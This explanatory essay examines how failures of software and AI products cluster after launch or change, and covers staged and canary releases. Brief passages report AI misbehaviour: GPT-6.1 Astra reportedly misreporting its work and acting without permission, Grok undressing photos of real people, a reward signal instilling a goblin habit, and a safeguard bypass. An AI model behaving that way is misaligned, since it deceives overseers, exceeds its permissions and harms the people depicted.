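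Some unwanted behaviour instead grows over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and similar creatures in their answers. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI considered this harmless, but the increase was even larger with GPT-5.4. Investigators then found that answers to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The rate of goblin mentions in these answers was nearly 80 times the rate in other answers.

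OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for the Nerdy personality, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. The habit spread to ordinary answers, probably in part because engineers reused some of the model's answers as training data. OpenAI removed the personality and the reward in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and had the same habit. The defect lasted so long largely because a single mention of a goblin is harmless, and few users would have reported it. OpenAI needed months to explain it, whereas the GPT-4o update caused obvious trouble within three days.

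### Hostile users and unexpected requests

Chatbot developers have often had to restrict new products within weeks. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, within a day of its launch in March 2016 because users had got it to post racist messages. In February 2023, ten days after launching Bing Chat, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions because longer ones had produced hostile and erratic replies. Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people in February 2024, three weeks after launch, because Google's attempt to make the images diverse had produced historically inaccurate pictures, including Black soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms.

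Only Tay's failure depended on users who set out to cause it. Ordinary users had long conversations with Bing Chat, and many of the people who asked Gemini for historical pictures were just curious. Developers can learn how ordinary people will use a product from a small trial, but a few friendly volunteers won't search for weaknesses as persistently as thousands of strangers.

Some harmful requests require no ingenuity. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a Grok feature for altering photographs of real people, and the feature complied with requests to undress them. Newswav reports that X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January. According to a company statement quoted by DW, the restrictions on editing images of real people in revealing clothing also applied to paying users. Testing one obvious request before launch would have exposed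 the problem.

This case is unusual because outsiders estimated the failures as a share of total output. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days. According to The Decoder, the group classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and judged that 101 of these probably showed children. Scaled up to all the images, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that probably showed children. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the second figure.

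The group counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, so the 65% is not a true failure rate. The count would have included the bikini picture of himself that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, posted on 31 December. Requests surged after that post, as other users discovered what Grok would do. This suggests that the number of failures grew in the days after launch as people copied one another, but without daily counts, the published totals can't show whether the rate per image also rose.

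A newly discovered weakness can lead a developer to disable a new model even when no harm has been reported. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic disabled its new model Claude Fable 5 for all customers in June 2026 after the US government issued an export control order, apparently over a possible way to bypass the model's safeguards.

### Models that developers hold back

Testing before launch catches some failures. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that problems such as deception could block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for deception mainly to track general progress. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on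 Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

The decision is consistent with the promise, though one cancelled release can't show how reliably the new policy works. Cancelled releases also affect the evidence on early failure, because problems that developers find before release never count as failures in use. The same was true of the submarines that the US Navy tested thoroughly before service. If developers get better at finding the obvious problems, a growing share of the failures that reach users will be rare or of a kind that no test measures. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

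## Failures that come late and clusters that are only apparent

As we saw with the weak units in the bathtub curve, a group's average failure rate can fall without any member improving, and it can keep falling for years. Suppose half the units in a batch fail at a rate of 0.1 a month and the other half at 0.01, and nobody repairs or replaces failed units. After t months, a fraction e^(−0.1t) of the weak units and e^(−0.01t) of the strong ones are still running.

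| Months in service | Weak units as a share of survivors | Average failure rate among survivors, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.055 |
| 6 | 37% | 0.043 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.033 |
| 24 | 10% | 0.019 |

*A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials* (Mi, 1998) shows that in mixtures of this kind, the share of strong units among the survivors grows with time. This benefits someone buying a used unit, because one that has lasted a year is more likely to be strong than a new one. But if the manufacturer has changed nothing, units made a year later will again start with a failure rate of 0.055.

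### Pooled data and unchanged systems

The classic example, first published in 1963, is Proschan's analysis of the times between successive air conditioning failures on Boeing 720 airliners (*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, 2000). Each aircraft's air conditioning failed at a constant rate, but the rate was higher on some aircraft than on others. In the pooled data for the fleet, the failure rate seemed to fall as the time since the last failure grew, which might have led an airline to conclude that repairs left the equipment fragile. *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013) explains that pooling the data implicitly assumes all the units are the same. Proschan warned that mixing units with different failure rates may well explain falling failure rates in other fields too.

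The pooled failure rate can fall even while every unit is getting worse. If each unit's failure rate in the first example rose every month by 1% of its starting value, each rate would be 12% higher after a year. The average rate among survivors would still fall from 0.055 to about 0.036.

The FDA recall figures for AI medical devices may reflect this effect, because Lee and colleagues counted only first recalls, so the worst devices left the group early. Suppose 7% of the devices had a constant 45% chance of a recall each year, and the other 93% had a constant 0.3% chance. Then 96.6%, 93.3% and 92.0% of all the devices would have had no recall after one, three and five years. The actual figures were 96.6%, 93.5% and 91.8%. Some of the clearest evidence of early failure in AI products is therefore compatible with no device having improved. A cautious first year would still be useful because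 it would expose many of the bad devices, but the remaining ones would be no better than when they went on sale.

Even when every customer runs an identical copy of a program, some customers have more failures than others. If demanding customers have failures at ten times the rate of undemanding ones, and each customer cancels after one failure, the average rate falls because the demanding customers tend to leave sooner, just as it does for the weak and strong units. New customers can also lower the average without anyone leaving. If the first 1,000 customers have 0.08 failures a month each, and 1,000 newcomers with 0.01 each join every month, the average falls to 0.024 by the fifth month.

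This probably explains some of the sixfold fall that Jalote and Murphy found for product A, but not all of it. Undemanding new users can lower the average number of failures per user without lowering the total. But the total also fell, from 1,218 reported failures in the eighth month to 1,058 in the eleventh, despite another 17,600 sales. Some existing users had probably learned to avoid failures, stopped reporting them or given up on the product.

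### Which failures get into the record

News organisations tend to pay more attention to a product's launch than to its third year. The AI Incident Database draws on press articles such as The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), so the failures it records depend on what journalists choose to cover. Suppose a chatbot causes ten failures a month for two years, and journalists write about half of them in the first month but only one in 20 in the second year. A database of their articles would show five failures in the first month and one every two months in the second year.

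Withdrawals also make failures look more concentrated early in deployment. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day, so all of its failures were early. Systems still running a year after launch are mostly those that did well enough for their owners to keep them. Developers replace many AI models within a year, before later failures can occur.

The number of known defects also depends on how hard people look. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. By June 2026, these firms were disclosing more than four times as many flaws a month as in 2025. They were searching with a much better tool, so the rise doesn't mean their software had become four times worse.

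### The clock error at Dhahran

Some failures become more likely the longer a system runs. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

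After the radar detected a missile, Patriot's software predicted where the missile would appear next and processed signals only from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second since its last restart, then converted the count to seconds using 24-bit numbers. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the converted time was wrong by about one part in a million. The error grew by 0.0034 seconds for each hour the computer ran.

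The last column of the table scales up an Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after eight hours.

| Hours since restart | Clock error, seconds | Shift of the range gate, metres | Shift as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The Patriot system could not track a Scud once its range gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

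Patriot's designers had expected it to face aircraft flying at up to Mach 2 and to operate for only a few hours in one place. In 1991, crews first used it against Scuds, which flew at about Mach 5, so the same clock error moved the range gate two and a half times as far. The batteries were also defending fixed sites, so crews kept them running for days.

*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) reports that an incomplete repair made the Patriot's timing error worse. When a program subtracts one time from another, an error that affects both in the same way largely cancels out. Programmers had written a more accurate conversion routine but inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the error no longer cancelled out.

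Patriot was a mature system by calendar time, and it had recently been put into new operating conditions. But the failure came late in the battery's continuous run. One-hour tests that each began with a restart would have missed the defect no matter how many were run, while a single 24-hour test with a simulated Scud would have exposed it.

The Army had a warning two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which US commanders had declined to do for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on the 16th. But officials assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target, and did not work out how long that was. On the 21st they warned users of "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. The new software reached Dhahran on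 the 26th, one day after the attack.

A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the error to zero. Installing any software update also required a shutdown, so the defect would have been less likely to show up in a battery that was updated often. With correct timing, the battery could have engaged the Scud, though it might not have destroyed it.

### Attackers who need time to learn

Ordinary users run into defects by accident, but attackers have to search for security flaws, which takes time because they must first learn the program. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 widely used programs. For each release, it compared the time until the first public report of an exploitable flaw with the time from that report to the second.

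In 431 releases, or 62%, the interval from release to the first discovered flaw was longer than the interval from the first flaw to the second. If people found flaws at a constant rate, this would happen in about half the releases, and if discoveries slowed down as they do for ordinary defects, in fewer than half. The median first interval was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54. Clark and colleagues call this early quiet period the honeymoon effect.

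They attribute it to attackers' unfamiliarity with new software. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a release also existed in an earlier version, so attackers had had longer to study that code. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was new to that release. Windows XP had 28 known flaws in its first year but 119 in a single year when it was about six years old, although more people were probably searching for them by then.

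There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Only 50% of releases for 2001 and 49% for 2004 had a honeymoon, about what a constant rate of discovery would produce. Some new releases also contained flaws that were already public on release day. When Clark and colleagues included these, the median ratio fell to 1.0, so the honeymoon disappeared. They also suggest that one discovery may attract other attackers or make similar flaws easier to find. In that case, a short second interval would be a result of the first discovery and weak evidence of how safe the release was before it.

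*Moving Targets*, by Clark, Collis and colleagues, later tested the idea on the web browser Firefox. In 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version every six weeks, each adding an average of 290,000 lines of code. It also maintained a slower edition that received little except security fixes. About 90% of the 465 flaws disclosed in the rapid versions also affected the slower edition, so they were in older, shared code. Of the other 45, only five came from a new release and became public during its six weeks as the current version.

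The small number of early discoveries in Firefox doesn't show that attackers needed a learning period, as the honeymoon effect would suggest, because six weeks is a short time in the life of a security flaw. TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* reports that flaws in 11 open-source projects stayed in the code for four years on average. If people discovered them at a constant rate, they would find only about 3% within six weeks.

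Software may become safer over longer periods. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, found that Firefox became less vulnerable over nine years and that the operating system OpenBSD did so over 22 years. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), by Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, examined 11 projects and found that flawed code tends to have a shorter life than sound code, which suggests that code matures. These findings don't rule out a honeymoon, because a release could have a few quiet months, then a period when many vulnerabilities are found, then a long decline.

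AI may shorten any honeymoon, because a model like Claude Mythos Preview can search a large new program without weeks of human study. Defenders can use such models too. Mosk found that the share of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, and the share falls whenever firms disclose more flaws while that number stays the same. Mosk counted disclosures by calendar month, so we can't tell from the figures whether attackers now find flaws sooner after a release.

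### Models whose inputs change

A machine-learning model can become less accurate without anyone altering it, because the cases it receives no longer resemble its training data. This is called drift. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will enter hospital or die within 90 days. The study applied the version trained on 2016 data to more than 5 million patients a year, and mainly analysed the 10% with the highest scores. The percentages in the table are calculated from the study's published classification rates.

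| Year of risk score | Patients who entered hospital or died | Share of those patients the model had flagged | Share of flagged patients who entered hospital or died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 19% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 16% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14% |

The decline in the last column came mainly from a change in the patients, although it looks like the effect of an ageing model. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the decline amounted to 18,288 more false alarms. The model flagged 48% of the patients who went on to enter hospital or die in both 2016 and 2020, but such cases became 21% rarer. Because the model still flagged a tenth of all patients, the share of correct flags fell by about the same proportion.

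The decline was also sudden. There was no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. The largest drop came with the December 2019 scores, which the researchers compared with outcomes up to March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic was beginning. The Veterans Health Administration had begun using the model in January 2019, about a year before the drop, so tests on the 2017 and 2018 data before launch would have found no significant drift.

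In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency patients at an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. The model remained good at ranking patients by their chance of admission, but its forecast of the number of beds needed was wrong by an average of 7.4 a day, when the hospital was admitting roughly 60 patients a day. A standard accuracy measure would have missed this problem. The worst quarter was early 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID wave. Retraining the model every six months cut the average error to 4.0 beds, though its errors still grew over the six years.

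Drift is much faster on some tasks than on others. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a model that predicted engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Its score fell steadily from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in a year, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Retraining the model every quarter largely restored its accuracy. *Drift Happens* (2026) reports a decay of only 2.5% to 2.8% for five text models tested on scientific papers written after their training data.

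Retraining reduces drift, but it also produces a new version of the model, which may have new defects. If an owner retrains every month, any of the twelve versions released each year could be worse than the one it replaced.

### Matching each mechanism to a measure of age

To tell these mechanisms apart, an operator needs to record more than the date of each failure.

| Mechanism | How failures change with age | What resets it | Data that would reveal it |
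|---|---|---|---|
| Weak units fail first | Rate falls with the age of the units | New or refurbished units | Failures and units in service at each age |
| Parts wear out | Rate rises with each unit's age or use | Replacing the part | The same counts, continued for many years |
| Engineers repair defects | Rate falls with exposure since release, if repairs keep up | New code or new kinds of input | Failures per request, by version and defect |
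| Users learn or finish setting up | Rate falls with each user's time with the product | New users or a redesign | First-month failure rates of earlier and later users |
| New inputs trigger an old defect | Rate jumps when operating conditions change | Another change in conditions | The cause of each failure and the time since the last change |
| A new version adds a defect | Rate jumps when the version changes | Another release or a rollback | Results from both versions on the same inputs |
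| Use grows but reliability does not change | Number rises with exposure, while the rate stays flat | Nothing, because the rate has not changed | Failures divided by requests |
| A group mixes good and bad units or customers | Average rate falls with time since the group started | New members | A separate failure rate for each unit or customer |
| Press interest fades, or owners withdraw bad systems | Recorded failures fall with calendar time since launch | A new launch | Complete logs for every system launched, including withdrawn ones |
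| An error builds up while a program runs | Rate rises with continuous running time | A restart | Failures by hours since restart, and long test runs |
| Attackers learn the software | Discoveries may rise with calendar time since release, at least at first | Large amounts of new code | When each flaw entered the code, when someone found it, and how many people were looking |
| Inputs drift away from the training data | Errors rise with time since training, often in jumps | Retraining | An unchanged model's accuracy on recent cases |
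| People trust the system more and check it less | Missed errors rise with each person's time using it | A visible failure or new staff | The share of deliberately planted errors that people catch |

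## How staged rollout and canary releases work

A canary release runs a new version beside the old one in real use, on a small scale, and compares their failures. This is the most direct way to find out whether the new version has added a defect.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's handbooks on running large online services, gives an example. A new version of a web service fails on 20% of requests. If every user gets it, 20% of all requests fail, but if it handles 5% of the traffic, 1% fail. Engineers who watch only the total may not notice an extra 1%, so they need to count errors separately for each version.

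### The steps of a release

Engineers begin by choosing who gets the new version first. Staff and volunteers are easy to recruit, but they may use the product differently from everyone else. Netflix therefore assigns users to the old or new version at random, as Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) describe in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*.

An update to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, passes through test, canary and pilot stages. It then goes to a lightly used region, a busier one, half of the paired regions and finally the other half. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe this sequence in *Gandalf*, a paper about the program of the same name, which monitors Azure's releases and can stop them.

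Running the new version alongside the old one allows them to be compared over the same period. Google warns against replacing the old version completely and comparing figures from before and after, because the figures can change a lot over time regardless of the release. If a service were released on a Monday, for example, weekday traffic would be compared with weekend traffic. However, versions running at the same time often share databases and networks. If the canary overloads a shared database, the old version slows down too, and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore also recommends fixed limits, such as a maximum acceptable error rate for the whole service.

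Google suggests ranking the possible measures for a canary release by how well they reflect problems that users would notice, and using no more than about a dozen. Failed requests and slow responses are good candidates, while memory use is a weaker one because it can rise without harming anybody. Each extra measure also adds a chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent measures and a 5% chance on each, a good release would set off at least one alarm 46% of the time.

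Netflix measures how long a title takes to start after a user presses play. A new version could make a few users wait much longer without changing the average, so Lindon and colleagues compare the full distribution of waiting times between users on the old version and users on the new one.

How long to watch a canary depends partly on how often a team releases, since a team that releases 20 times a day can't hold each version for a day. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, the first stage usually lasts from a few hours to a day, followed by stages of 10%, 50% and 100% of users. Gandalf, Azure's system for monitoring rollouts, runs two checks at once. The fast check covers the hour before and after each machine's update and produces a decision in about five minutes. The slower check covers 30 days and takes about three hours, and it can stop a rollout that has already passed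 the fast check.

The team also needs a rule for continuing or stopping, preferably written before it sees the results. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guide to a widely used release tool, suggests scoring each canary and starting with thresholds of 75 and 95. A score below 75 stops the release, and a score of 95 or more passes it. Gandalf outputs "go" or "no-go" based on how many machines, clusters and customers a problem has affected.

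People can override such rules, but a later stage can still catch the mistake. In one Azure release, Gandalf reported failures in a different component from the one engineers were updating. The team said from experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager overrode Gandalf's decision. Gandalf flagged the update again at the pilot stage, and this time the team investigated properly and found that the update was at fault. Engineers had already deployed a fix by the time customers in the pilot regions complained.

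If the canary fails, engineers return its users to the old version. Some firms keep the old version running on standby machines so they can switch back almost instantly, but this requires twice the equipment. A rollback restores the old software but doesn't undo what the bad version has already done, such as deleting files or making mistaken payments.

Canary releases are now routine at many software firms. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen report that CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses canary releases for over 80% of its service releases. They expect firms to need such checks more as AI writes more of the code.

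### How much use a stage needs

If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The middle column of the table gives this chance for a version that fails once in 10,000 uses.

| Uses, n | Chance of seeing at least one failure | Upper limit on the failure rate if none occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 3,333 |
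| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 33,333 |

People sometimes expect 10,000 uses to be enough to reveal a one-in-10,000 failure, but more than a third of such trials would show nothing.

The last column shows what a team can conclude after n uses without a failure. A version with failure rate p gets through n uses without failing with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure with at least 95% probability. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence limit. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that this confidence describes how surprising the failure-free result would be if the rate were higher. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what the team believed beforehand, so it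 isn't necessarily 95%.

The formula assumes that somebody notices every failure and that each use is independent. If ten customers all do the same thing, 30,000 requests from them provide far less evidence than 30,000 from different people.

Detection is harder for most canaries, because the old version sometimes fails too and the team has to detect an increase. The next table shows roughly how many requests the new version must handle for an 80% chance of detecting an increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It assumes that the old version fails once in 1,000 requests, that the team knows this rate accurately, and that the team tests once. The last column applies this to the booking program described at the start, with 400,000 requests a month, 5% of which go to the canary.

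| Failure rate of the new version | Requests needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five times the old rate | 1,100 | Under 2 days |
| Twice the old rate | 9,000 | About 2 weeks |
| 10% above the old rate | 640,000 | 32 months |

Spotify therefore describes the first stage as a check for severe problems, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and leaves subtler comparisons to the larger stages. A firm as small as the booking company could not detect a 10% increase in any reasonable time, even with half its users on each version.

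Making a canary smaller mainly reduces the number of requests that fail while engineers are rolling back a faulty version. They must still see the same number of failures to recognise the problem. Imagine a service that receives 100,000 requests a minute, and a new version that fails on 1% of those it handles. Engineers recognise the problem after 30 failures, then take 20 minutes to roll back. After a full release, they would see 30 failures within two seconds, but about 20,000 more requests would fail before the rollback was complete. With a canary that receives 1% of requests, they would take three minutes to see 30 failures, and only about 200 more requests would fail.

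### Why repeated checks need a different test

Engineers want to stop a bad release as soon as possible, so they tend to check the results every few minutes. But an ordinary statistical test set to a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if they run it once. Even when two versions are identical, the measured difference between them varies randomly over time, and each check is another chance to mistake a large random difference for a real one.

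Lindon and colleagues measured how often repeated checks cause false alarms by simulating 100 canary releases in which the two versions were identical. They repeated each statistical test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 simulations. A sequential test, which allows for any number of checks, gave none.

A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each check than an ordinary test does, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5%. In the formulas that Lindon and colleagues use, the margin of error on one version's distribution after 5,000 observations is about 1.9 percentage points for a single check and 3.9 for unlimited checks. Halving a margin takes about four times as much data, so a team that plans to check only once is better off with the ordinary test.

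For large failures, the tradeoff is worthwhile. In a real Netflix canary, a bug stopped some devices from playing titles, and the sequential test detected it in 11 seconds. In another, the test took 65 seconds to detect longer waits before titles started. Netflix's previous method would have needed 30 minutes or more. These are two selected successes, and the paper doesn't report how often the test missed a bad release.

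### Gaining confidence from use without failures

For some systems, even one failure in the canary would be unacceptable, and meeting the 3/n rule would take an impractical amount of use. US drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. It can't drive that far before release, and doing so after release would expose the public to the risk it is trying to measure.

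Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how much more use a company can allow after some use without a failure, while keeping the chance of any failure below, say, 5%. If that further use is also free of failures, it justifies a larger amount, and so on.

Engineers can estimate a system's risk by combining its record of use with what they believed beforehand. In an example from Strigini (2025), an engineer is 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions, but sees a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true rate is one in 100. The average risk is then about one in 1,000, nearly all of it due to the doubt. A system that failed once in 100 missions would almost never complete 1,000 without failing, so 1,000 safe missions would reduce the average risk to about one in 7 million.

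Real doubt isn't confined to a single alternative rate, so Bishop and colleagues take the worst case over all of them. Let P be the probability, judged before release, that the system has no defect that could cause the failure. If it does have one, let x be the chance that it would have got through the past use anyway. The probability that it also gets through k times as much further use is

[P + (1 − P)·x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)·x]

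Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer. For P = 90% and k = 5, that value is about 0.69, and the answer is 94%. The worst case occurs at an intermediate value of x for the same reason as in Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling. The result holds regardless of how the engineers' doubt is spread over the possible failure rates.

The table shows the prior confidence P that a company needs.

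| Further use, as a multiple of past use | For a 90% chance of no failure | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A company needs little prior confidence in a system to trust it for slightly more use than it has already had. But to be 95% sure that the system will run without failure for a hundred times its past use, the company must already be almost 95% sure before looking at the system's record, so the record adds very little.

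These multiples apply to the amount of use, which accumulates faster as a fleet grows. With k = 5 and a fixed number of vehicles, one safe year supports five more. If the company adds vehicles at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time. It reaches six times its first-year amount after √6, or 2.45, years, so one safe year supports only another 1.45. Five safe years at that constant rate support another 7.2, but only 5.8 if the company then doubles production. A company can use this calculation to decide how fast to expand.

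Bishop and colleagues apply this to a small trial of driverless cars. A company that is 80% confident in the cars and wants a 90% chance of no accident can set k at 3, which means it can plan three times as many vehicle-months as it has already completed safely. One safe month with one car supports three cars in the second month. If that month is also safe, the company could run nine cars in the third. After a safe third month, it has 13 vehicle-months of safe use, enough to support the nine cars for another 4.3 months.

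The argument holds only if each use has the same independent chance of failure, so neither the vehicles nor their surroundings can change. A summer trial, for example, is weak evidence of how the vehicles will perform on winter roads. A single failure invalidates the argument. Engineers also have to justify P by other means, because the calculation can't supply it. As a warning, Bishop and colleagues cite the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose developers were confident enough to launch it with control software that was certain to destroy it.

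They think a high P is plausible for simple equipment in controlled places, such as an automatic crane in a factory, but not for a car's full driving software on public roads. For the car trial, they rely on confidence that the accident rate is very low rather than zero. This approximation works only for a short early period. Frequent updates are another difficulty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites later work that applies evidence from an old version to a new one, but some of this work has to assume that the new version is better.

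### Outages from changes that bypassed the stages

Some of the largest recent outages happened at companies that already released their software in stages. In each case, something other than a new version of the software reached every machine at once.

CrowdStrike, a US security firm, makes a program called Falcon that runs deep inside Windows and looks for attacks. In 2024 the firm released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind, but it sent files describing new attack methods to everyone immediately. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers. According to the company's root-cause report, the file made Falcon look for a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. The defect had been on customers' machines for months, but earlier files had not used the 21st value. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after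 78 minutes, which did not help computers that had already crashed and could not restart. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too, and lets customers decide when to accept them.

In Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025, as in Knight's staged installation, new code was released gradually but triggered everywhere at once. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a feature to the system that checks each customer's usage limits, and had released it region by region from 29 May. The new code ran only if a certain kind of policy existed, and none did during the rollout, so the rollout never tested it. On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking system crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched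 off the feature in most regions within 40 minutes. The largest region took almost three hours to recover because so many programs restarted there at once. Google promised to spread such data gradually, to put new features behind switches that are off by default, and to let requests through when the checking system fails.

On 18 November 2025, a gradual change made a failure harder to diagnose at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Engineers were gradually changing permissions in a database that produced a file every five minutes to help Cloudflare's software recognise automated visitors. Each new file went to every machine. The parts of the database that the engineers had already changed produced a file more than twice the normal size, which exceeded a limit in the software and made it crash. At first, good and bad files alternated, depending on which part of the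 database produced them, so the network kept recovering and failing again (Cloudflare, 2025). Staff suspected an attack. They restored an old file about three hours after the first errors.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that a second outage, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. InfoQ (2026) reports that both outages followed nearly instant worldwide changes to configuration, the settings and data that control how software behaves. Cloudflare's remedy was to release configuration in monitored stages with automatic rollback, as it already did with software. In 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages.

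Speed was the reason for at least some of these exceptions. Attackers change their methods quickly, and a security company that takes a week to distribute a defence leaves its customers exposed for that week. But a canary can be short when the likely failure is severe. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers soon after reaching them, so releasing it to 0.1% of the affected machines for a few minutes would have crashed about 8,500 computers and left little doubt about the cause.

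### How often changes cause outages

Google says that new software and configuration trigger a majority of its incidents. The FCA's figure for British financial firms was 17% of material incidents. Google's share may be higher partly because it changes its systems constantly. Definitions may also explain part of the gap, since an investigator can name a new release as the trigger of an incident and something else, such as a lack of capacity, as its cause.

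Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, so, like the FCA's firms, it struggled to work out which failures its changes had caused. Gandalf counts each fault as a vote for the updates that the machine received before it and against those received afterwards, which could not have caused it. It then checks whether the fault is concentrated on machines with the suspect update. Votes count eight times as much in the first hour after an update as after three days. Li and colleagues say that most catastrophic problems at Azure appear within that hour, which is direct evidence that such failures cluster soon after a change. The weighting makes slow defects harder to trace to the right update. For example, one faulty update deleted a folder without causing immediate trouble, and Gandalf later attributed the failure to a different update that tried to use the folder.

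Li and colleagues also give counts for more than 1,200 regional deployments of Azure's management services in 2018. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. So about 3% of the deployments had a real problem, close to the 3.8% that the FCA found for major changes, though one bad update could count in several regions. The paper gives Gandalf's detection rate as 99.8%, but that appears to be the share of its approvals that were correct. By the usual definition, the detection rate was 95%, since Gandalf caught 37 of the 39 real problems.

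Over the study period, Gandalf detected 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' programs. It stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before they reached full production. That percentage covers only the rollouts it detected, and the pilot regions already had some customers. Li and colleagues report that no bad rollout of these updates caused a major outage, though smaller problems may have gone undetected.

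Canary releases can prevent only some incidents. Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. That is a Google Cloud article recommending the method, so I would treat the estimate as a rough guide.

### What a canary misses

Some defects take longer to cause a failure than the canary lasts. An update to Azure's network software crashed machines 24 to 72 hours after they received it, because an installation script had missed one type of hardware. The update would have passed a canary of a few hours. Gandalf's longer monitoring detected the problem while the update was still at the canary stage. Lengthening every stage would catch more of these defects but also delay repairs and security fixes.

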